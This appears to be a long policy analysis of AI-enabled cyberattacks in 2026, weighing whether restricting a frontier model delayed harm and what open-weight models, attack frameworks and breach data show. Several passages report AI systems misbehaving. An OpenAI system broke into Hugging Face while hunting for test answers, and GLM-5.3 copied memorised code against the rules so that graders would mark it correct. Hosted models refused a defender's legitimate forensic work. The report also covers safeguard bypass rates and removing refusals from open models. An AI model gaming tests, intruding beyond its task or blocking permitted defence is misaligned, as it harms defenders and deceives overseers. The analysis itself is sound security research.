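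The six successes are also not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about another $100,000 and failed. The researchers warn that attempts with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights a few days later. Anthropic had already reported a success against Chrome with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), Flash built a reliable attack for $20.40. The two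 results are compatible if Anthropic told Flash which flaw to use, as it did with models in earlier tests on Firefox, because finding a usable flaw among unreleased fixes takes much more work.

### Why a fix helps attackers

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

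Repairing flaws early in a restriction therefore carries a risk that depends on when open-weight models catch up. In the spring, an attacker limited to open-weight models could do little with most browser fixes. By September, the same attacker had GLM-5.3, and any fix that was public but not yet installed pointed to a flaw the model might exploit. If fixes take two months to reach users, as in one version of the worked model, this risk applies to every fix maintainers published in July and August. Leaving the flaws unfixed would still have been worse, because GLM-5.3 can also find flaws without a published fix to guide it, and users would have had no fix to install.

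Releasing fixes sooner gives attackers less time. If a fix becomes public G days before it ships, and an exploit takes E days to build, users are exposed for G − E days before they can get the update. For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, from versions released in February and March, the median gap was 19 days. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have had 17 days to use it. Shortening the gap to a week would leave five days, and shortening it to two days would leave none, although an attacker as fast as GLM-5.3's best attempt would still have a day and a half.

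Mozilla has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, but GLM-5.3 still compromised every version. An individual fix can take longer than a week to reach users if it has to pass through a test version first. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes from test versions to the main release more quickly, and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

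When open-source projects keep fixes private, fewer people can test them before release. But Landolt and colleagues' simulation now looks too optimistic about published fixes. Attackers in the simulation stopped relying on these fixes once they reached everybody within about two weeks. Against an attacker with GLM-5.3, they would probably have to reach everybody in closer to two days.

Keeping the source code secret does not solve the problem either, because the update contains the fix. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security updates to the core of Windows, in the form users receive them. The model turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Administrators who use such ratings to decide what to install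 first may be postponing the wrong updates. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same with Windows.

After a patch is released, the remaining delay is on the user's side. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Medical devices and industrial controllers often have to wait for scheduled maintenance, so a faster release helps them much less.

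### Whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview

Exploitation is the fairest basis for comparing the two models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into complete attacks, and was less worried about its ability to find them.

GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos on Anthropic's own measure. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. At those rates, an attacker would need about eight attempts per exploit with GLM-5.3 and seven with Mythos. The difference could easily be due to chance. If each model had made 500 attempts, for example, the margin of error on the two-point gap would be about four points.

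Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from evidence that a free model is dangerous. The result also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and its prediction that others would soon catch up. On the other hand, Anthropic gains little by telling customers that they can download a model nearly as good as its restricted one.

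GLM-5.3 did less well on ExploitBench, where it scored well below Mythos 5 by Z.ai's own figures. The benchmark has 41 tasks and gives partial credit for each capability a model gains on the way to a full exploit. *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai combined the capabilities from three runs of each task, so the model's score of 54.4% does not mean that it built exploits for 54.4% of the flaws. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever building an exploit that could run arbitrary code. Anthropic's percentages, by contrast, count only attacks that worked.

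On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems. Four months before the release of its weights was late April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about when OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5. Barry found a longer lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag points to late January to late February, when the best closed model was at most Claude Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ by only two or three months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the dates they imply.

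Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when something failed. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

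Irregular's result suggests a longer lag for this kind of work, though it does not compare GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. The company first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

| Tester | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.3 | Had it caught up with Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of attempts that produced a working exploit | 12%, against 14% for Mythos | Very nearly |
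| CAISI | Cyber ability compared with leading US systems | About 4 months behind | Probably |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | No direct comparison |
| Epoch AI | Combined index of cyber ability | 6–7 months behind | No |

Epoch AI's Firefox study cannot settle whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview, because the two models were tested differently. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview each of 18 fixes separately and had it attack only the browser's JavaScript engine, run separately from the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours. GLM-5.3 had to choose the fixes itself and get through the whole browser's protections, but it had up to two days for each Firefox version.

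GLM-5.3 had probably come close to Mythos Preview at building a single exploit while remaining weaker at long attacks. The extra time that restrictions gave browser defenders had run out by September, but companies worried about an AI system working its way through their whole network may have had longer.

Memorised code complicates any test of finding flaws. In one of Irregular's tests, researchers had inserted flaws into open-source code, and GLM-5.3 used code memorised from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model can find an inserted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorised, but it can't do this when the flaw was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear whether this inflates GLM-5.3's results more than its rivals'.

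GLM-5.3 also repeatedly copied code from memory in tests that explicitly prohibited it. A grader who looked only at the final answers would have marked them correct. The Firefox study is much less vulnerable to this problem. Z.ai had finished the model by mid-August, so its training data is unlikely to include fixes that were still unreleased in late September and October.

### What an attacker would still have to do

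GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to prevent misuse, so the remaining obstacles are mostly outside the model. It refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Epoch AI's researchers attacked an offline copy of Firefox that nobody was monitoring. A company, however, may notice strange traffic from an employee's computer and disconnect it before the attacker can use anything stolen. Researchers can easily retry a failed attack in a laboratory, but each failure against a real network gives its defenders another chance to notice. These results therefore probably overstate what GLM-5.3 could do to a well-defended organisation. They are a better guide to the risk for a home user or a small business with no security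 staff.

Setting up the attack also took skill. The study was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but researchers with a large budget built its test environment. An amateur might waste more than they did, while an experienced criminal could skip many of their experiments. Once one person has a working set-up, others can copy it, and their cost falls towards the $1,000 per version.

An attacker with a finished exploit still has to find victims, bring them to the malicious page and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues note that these steps also take time and resources, although a shortage of expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other step. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. If writing the exploit now takes two days, the other steps largely determine how soon an attack can follow. Criminals who already run phishing campaigns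 have experience with most of these steps, so they are likely to benefit from faster exploit writing sooner than beginners are.

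## Attacks observed after comparable models became downloadable

In the three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States reported a wave of cyberattacks. British and American agencies found that attackers had used AI tools in many of them, often running on open-weight models. But the models attackers used most were probably much weaker than GLM-5.3, so these attacks are a poorer test of the restriction on Mythos Preview than their timing makes them seem.

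### Break-ins with ready-made AI tools

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about *agentic offensive frameworks*, which connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can probe a network, try an attack and use the result to choose the next one. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so open weights explain only part of the rise.

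The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had seemed less sure that attacks were increasing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers mostly used AI to find forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and seldom to exploit newly discovered flaws.

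The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer published free of charge. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, dates the release to July and the first malicious use to August or earlier. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In South Korea, attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a ConnectWise backup service, gave access to more than 2,250 further accounts.

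The engineer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement to October or earlier. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), an executive order directs the agency to replace the usual term with this one.

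Four days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) matches the NCSC's assessment that the tools add speed and scale but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) lists recent incidents at five federal departments, including Defense and the Treasury, but it is unclear how many involved AI. According to Skinner, officials blamed technical faults for most of the outages that hit US agencies in the autumn.

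The American evidence that attackers used AI is strong because it includes analysis of the attackers' own copies of ARTEX. The evidence that open weights mattered is weaker. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude and GPT as well as to Chinese models, though DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common. Attackers could have downloaded a model or paid for a hosted service.

Attackers also don't seem to have needed a model close to Mythos Preview. Even DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is more powerful than its Flash model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. If a Flash model was good enough for most of these break-ins, restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented or delayed them.

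### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the data breaches that businesses report after unauthorised access to their systems. This table comes from the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), with daily averages added.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people | Number of people affected unknown |
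|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and about nine times the rate in spring. The total affected by leaks since April is about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were affected by more than one leak and counted each time. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the count excludes financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be larger.

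One attack can produce several reports, however, because when a company outsources its data handling, both the supplier and the client may report the same breach. At September's rate, 16 days would have produced about 160 reports, so the excess in October is about 670. Breaches at seven suppliers with around 100 affected clients each could account for all of it. The headline of *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such breaches did become more common. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) counts 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September. By that measure, attacks rose to about two and a half times September's level, which is a large increase but only half of what the regulator's daily rate implies.

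Companies may also have become quicker to report. They reported 24% of October's cases without knowing how many people were affected, compared with 6% of cases from April to August. But even without those cases, the daily rate rose nearly fivefold, and the number of very large leaks rose too.

The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker than the evidence that attacks surged. The regulator does not mention AI in its table. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes only concern over "possible" use of Chinese-developed AI. In the second article, security experts also blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread. Breaches were already increasing before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Xinhua cites 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year,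 or about 105 a month, and April's figure was already well above that average.

### The October run of disclosures

In the second half of October, developers announced so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". An announced flaw gives attackers an opportunity, but it causes harm only if someone exploits it before users install a fix.

The two most serious flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and could let an attacker take over the computer that hosts a site. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the security company Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, while another company, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers then spent about two months preparing fixes with OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others. This work ended nearly eight weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so it began at about the time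 they were published.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a 14-year-old bug that human developers had known about since 2024 but had not thought important. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) reports that researchers working with AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Flaws that maintainers have dismissed may deserve another look, since a better model can make them more dangerous.

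The PHP Foundation planned to release both fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October and told users to get ready, but the secrecy ended more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, of the software-security company Chainguard, later said he had decided to ship fixed versions before the agreed time, and apologised for the extra stress on the maintainers.

Lorenc's account also shows that the secrecy gave little protection. On the Friday before, his team had learned only that something was coming in PHP, and that night they found the same flaw by asking a frontier model to look for bad vulnerabilities there. Anyone else with such a model could have done the same after the foundation's public notice. Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw by 17 October, four days before the release. The attackers may have found it independently or heard about it from somebody involved, and the difference matters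 a great deal for how to handle the next such flaw.

Many website owners took their sites offline or stopped accepting posts until the fix arrived. The Internet Archive came under attack soon after the announcement and briefly went offline. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said staff used Claude to write fixes for older versions of PHP and used models running on their own machines to simulate attacks. Mowshowitz compares the episode to the Y2K bug, where a lot of preparation prevented most of the harm, and thinks it could have gone much worse.

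PHP was one of many cases. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to the head of the NCSC. Chainguard had collected over 40,000 findings in more than 500 open-source projects since June, 42% of them rated high or critical, but began disclosing them only on 28 September. Its post *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), which The Hacker News published, describes a deliberately harmless first batch of about 50 flaws, all of which developers had already fixed in the newest version without announcing them, while older versions were still in use. The timing of many disclosures this autumn therefore reflects when companies felt ready to publish, so counting them reveals little about when attackers learned of the flaws.

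### Whether an open Mythos would have been "more or less fine"

In early October, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about Mythos Preview had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign of much change. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. In his view, attacks would have increased, but this would have accelerated an existing problem rather than caused a sudden jump.

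On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert draws the important line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

The same post collects others' predictions from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain a huge supply of zero-days in essentially all software, and chaos to follow.

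The disaster Wiblin described has not happened. The reported losses are mostly stolen data and downtime, and Lambert judges that the chaos has been limited to people who run large digital products. Mowshowitz was right about the supply of flaws, at least as defenders see it, but no public record shows attackers using nearly that many. Anthropic was right that others would soon have the capability, but its phrase "could be severe" is too vague to be proved wrong. Lambert's claim that little had changed has proved the least accurate. When he wrote it, criminals were already using ARTEX, by the FBI's dating, and Japan's reports were rising fivefold. His prediction of an acceleration has been more accurate.

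Another problem with Lambert's reasoning is that it treats the release of GLM-5.3 in August as a test of what would have happened if Mythos had been openly released in April, even though defenders spent the months in between fixing flaws. The inference holds only if those repairs achieved very little, because otherwise the same model could have done far more damage in April than in September. The record of open-source repairs gives some support to that assumption, but the record of large software companies counts against it.

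Most of the autumn attacks that the NCSC and CISA described exploited old weaknesses, and attackers could have carried out many of them in the spring with a cheaper model if a tool like ARTEX had existed. People on the other side therefore make a similar mistake if they present these attacks as the disaster that the restriction delayed.

### What else could explain the rise

The timing of the rise in attacks fits ARTEX as a cause at least as well as it fits GLM-5.3. ARTEX came out in July, criminals were using it by August, Britain saw attacks rise from September, and Japan's reports jumped in October. GLM-5.3's weights appeared in the middle of this sequence. Attacks could rise even if a company completely withheld the strongest models, because somebody had written better software around the weaker ones. Anthropic has similarly predicted that as AI hacking techniques become common, the most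 dangerous attackers will stand out by the code and tools they build around a model.

Better detection probably explains some of the increase. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network traffic, and some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex". After the FBI published these signs, security teams could search old records for them and find attacks they had missed or attributed to a person. But attackers who hide their tools well will be missing from the counts, so the counts could overstate or understate the real increase.

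Resold access makes it harder to blame open weights for the rise in attacks. If much of the rise came through resellers, tighter account checks would help more than a longer delay. In the passage Martin quotes, the NCSC lists both resellers and open models but doesn't say which matters more.

Attackers also need time to adopt a new capability, though perhaps not much for simple break-ins. ARTEX already works with several model families, including GLM, so someone using it with DeepSeek could switch models without building a new tool. Finding and exploiting new flaws in a well-defended product takes more work, and Epoch AI's researchers spent most of their Firefox budget on preparation. Three months without a wave of such attacks is therefore only weak evidence that one is not coming.

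### Telling postponed harm from reduced harm

Even a complete count of attacks would not show how many would have occurred if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The count also depends on how many attackers there are and how quickly they adopt the model, so it could rise even if the restriction led to most of the flaws being fixed, or stay low even if the restriction was useless. Observations more specific than the total would help.

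| Observation | If the restriction reduced harm | If it only postponed harm | Available in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the same model can exploit in software from March and from August | Far fewer in August | About as many | No; the published tests of GLM-5.3 did not compare the two |
| Attacks since August on products of firms with and without early access | Smaller rise for firms with early access | Similar rise for both | Not yet; Mosk's data end too early |
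| Attempts to use flaws that defenders fixed during the window | Many attempts, mostly failures | Few attempts, or many successes | Only in companies' private records |
| Total losses over several years | Lower than expected | As high as expected, but later | No, and estimates of what to expect will vary widely |

Comparing old and new software looks the most practical. A tester could have GLM-5.3 attack widely installed software as it stood in March and at the end of August, with the same budget each time. If 61% of the exploitable flaws from March remained in August, that would match quick repair in the worked model (r = 0.10), while 95% would match slow repair (r = 0.01). The test should use the versions people were actually running and count flaws added after March separately.

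Comparing products after August would include real attacks, but it would still have the problem that Anthropic chose its partners for their size and importance. Mosk measured the fall in the share of flaws exploited mostly during the window, so that result cannot replace this comparison.

A fair test would also have to exclude attacks that did not depend on the restricted capability. The FBI's list of entry methods includes administrator passwords written into web pages, interfaces with no login, and stolen credentials. Glasswing's partners were mainly looking for flaws in widely used software. The owner of an unprotected interface has to fix it locally, and could have done so in April without access to Mythos Preview.

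## Whether restrictions push users towards less-safeguarded open models

A restriction could backfire if the people it turns away move to open-weight models, because no developer can monitor or cut off a copy on a private server. Attackers, security staff and ordinary companies have all started using open models this year. Restrictions explain some of this shift among security staff but much less of it among attackers and companies.

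### Attackers who avoid monitored models

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting closed models mostly hurts defenders. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on a service where dedicated teams can spot and block them. They can instead take an open model a few months behind the frontier, strip out its refusals and train it further for hacking. Saxe therefore concludes that withholding a closed model does little to hinder attackers, and that it hurts defenders more because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe wants developers to offer their best cyber models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

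The main deterrent to attackers using a closed model is the developer's log of their activity. Saxe explained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that even attackers who kept their fake accounts open and got a model to help left a record of their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because anyone could retrain it to accept every request and run it on eight high-end chips in a warehouse. Saxe expected a black market for private access to such models.

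Yet many criminals have used closed models. Saxe's own post cites Anthropic's accounts of a hacker and a spying campaign that both relied on AI agents, and Google's account of attackers generating small programs as needed. The hacker whom Uren described also relied on closed models. Saxe also reads the threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as showing that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, such as reconnaissance and tricking people. That may be right, but a claim about how much AI helps attackers doesn't show that they avoid closed models.

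Developers can publish such reports because they keep logs, so Saxe is right that attackers risk exposure, though the risk evidently didn't deter all of them. We can't tell from the reports what share of attackers use closed models, because each company sees only the misuse it catches on its own service. Anthropic's figures, for example, don't include attackers who run GLM-5.2 privately.

Resold access weakens the deterrent further because a buyer can hide behind the reseller's account, though the developer can still read the requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes how major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. The Chinese developers were copying the models rather than hacking with them, but copying on that scale takes far more requests than most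 break-ins would.

Some evidence from the second half of the year fits Saxe's prediction better. The House report says that a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Attackers may have chosen these tools for privacy, but the tools are also cheap. The restriction on Mythos Preview probably didn't push attackers to them, because most of the autumn's attacks needed only a much weaker model and other closed models stayed on sale.

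### A defender whose requests were refused

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

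*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed an analysis in hours that would normally take days. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The system had been looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI staff were giving it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

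Here, safeguards clearly pushed a defender towards an open model, but Hugging Face's choice did not help any attacker. The company lost time during an emergency, and perhaps the help of a stronger model. The refusals would have hurt it more if the break-in had happened in May, before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, because the best open alternative was weaker then.

Hugging Face had another reason to prefer GLM-5.2. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's own systems, as they would have with a hosted model, even one that accepted every request. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". Hugging Face and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, both make money from open models. Delangue responded to OpenAI's announcement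 by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

It is hard to say how often this happens. The security-training company SANS expects security chiefs to recognise the refusals before any other part of the story, but this is its own judgement, not a survey finding. Refusals may explain why the Internet Archive's staff simulated attacks with models on their own machines during October's PHP emergency, but its founder didn't give a reason. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, though users who complain may well stay or move to another closed model.

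### Companies that choose on price

Most of the evidence of switching comes from ordinary companies, where there is the least reason to blame restrictions. On 20 November, the two Republican committee chairmen attributed the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American businesses to low cost, easy customisation and quality close to the frontier. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

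IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the use of Chinese models at the three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

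Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, a model that can break into a browser, is unlikely to have affected Airbnb's choice of model, because answering a guest's question about a refund doesn't require that capability. Airbnb and Anysphere had also almost certainly chosen their Chinese models before Anthropic announced the restriction in April, since the committees wrote to both companies about them that same month.

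American developers' standing policy of keeping their best weights private probably pushes more users towards open models than any temporary restriction does. A company that wants to retrain a model on its own data and run it on its own servers needs the weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* blames irregular American open releases, which businesses cannot plan around. It also says that Chinese models win largely on price because many hosting companies compete to run them.

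Both the chairmen and the companies had reasons to emphasise these motives. The chairmen want a national programme to build American open models, and a company explaining itself to Congress will prefer to talk about cost. Still, DoorDash's behaviour supports the explanation. In early July its co-founder Andy Fang wrote that Kimi K2.6 combined with Claude Fable 5 had beaten a pair of Claude models in internal tests for less money (杨, 2026, *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*). DoorDash sends simpler tasks to the Chinese model, so it was adding an open model to a closed one within days of Fable 5's return to the market.

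Cheap models can still bring security problems. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to jailbreak or to hijack with hidden instructions. The House report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Companies that use such models to write software could add new flaws while Project Glasswing's partners are removing old ones. But if companies choose these models for their price, that would happen with or without a restriction.

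### The shutdown of June 2026

The US directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a more direct test, because access stopped without warning. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

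The suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards shows how closely attack and defence overlap. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and other models on sale could do the same.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The restored model was less useful to some of them. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that it would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8.

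Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights less than a week after the shutdown began. In *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) reported worries about relying on American AI and an opening for the Chinese model. Usage data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, appear to confirm a large shift. In *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, 宋 (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's traffic rose 66% in the week of 22–28 June. Traffic to the Chinese models on OpenRouter's leaderboard rose 8.4%, to 20.4 trillion tokens, while traffic to the American ones fell 26%, to 4.3 trillion.

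The fall can't be the immediate effect of losing Fable 5, because the model was unavailable throughout that week and the week before. Much of the fall may come from how the figures are compiled. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had never suspended, dropped off the leaderboard that week, so its remaining traffic was no longer counted in the American total. GLM-5.2 had also been released as an open model less than two weeks earlier, and a good new model would have gained users anyway.

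The longer record suggests that the move towards Chinese models began before the shutdown. Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter by the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the directive. Over the year to June, the share of requests going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33%. Restoring access did not reverse the trend. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts six leading Chinese models at 111 of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 53%. The equivalent share in late June was about 44%.

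Switching is probably more common on OpenRouter than elsewhere, since its customers can change models easily and many choose on price. Its data also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and those that run open models themselves. Tokens measure volume rather than importance, so a cheap model sorting millions of receipts counts for more than an expensive one designing a product.

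Some of Anthropic's customers moved to another closed model rather than an open one. On 12 July, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about Fable 5. By then the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic would keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans, so a commercial decision had the same effect as a restriction. People who switched from Fable 5 to an OpenAI model were still using a service with safeguards and monitoring.

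The shutdown may have done more lasting damage to trust. Foreign companies now know that Washington can switch off an American model overnight. That gives them a good reason to keep an open model in reserve, since nobody can withdraw weights they have already downloaded. Such a shift would show up in their plans long before it showed up in weekly traffic.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used a difference-in-differences method to compare the public GitHub activity of about 1,800 programmers in Italy with that of 6,400 in Austria and France. Mosk later used the same method for Project Glasswing.

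On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to release a new version of their software. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%. The effect had disappeared by the third day. Other measures of output did not clearly change, and programmers with no listed organisation showed no effect.

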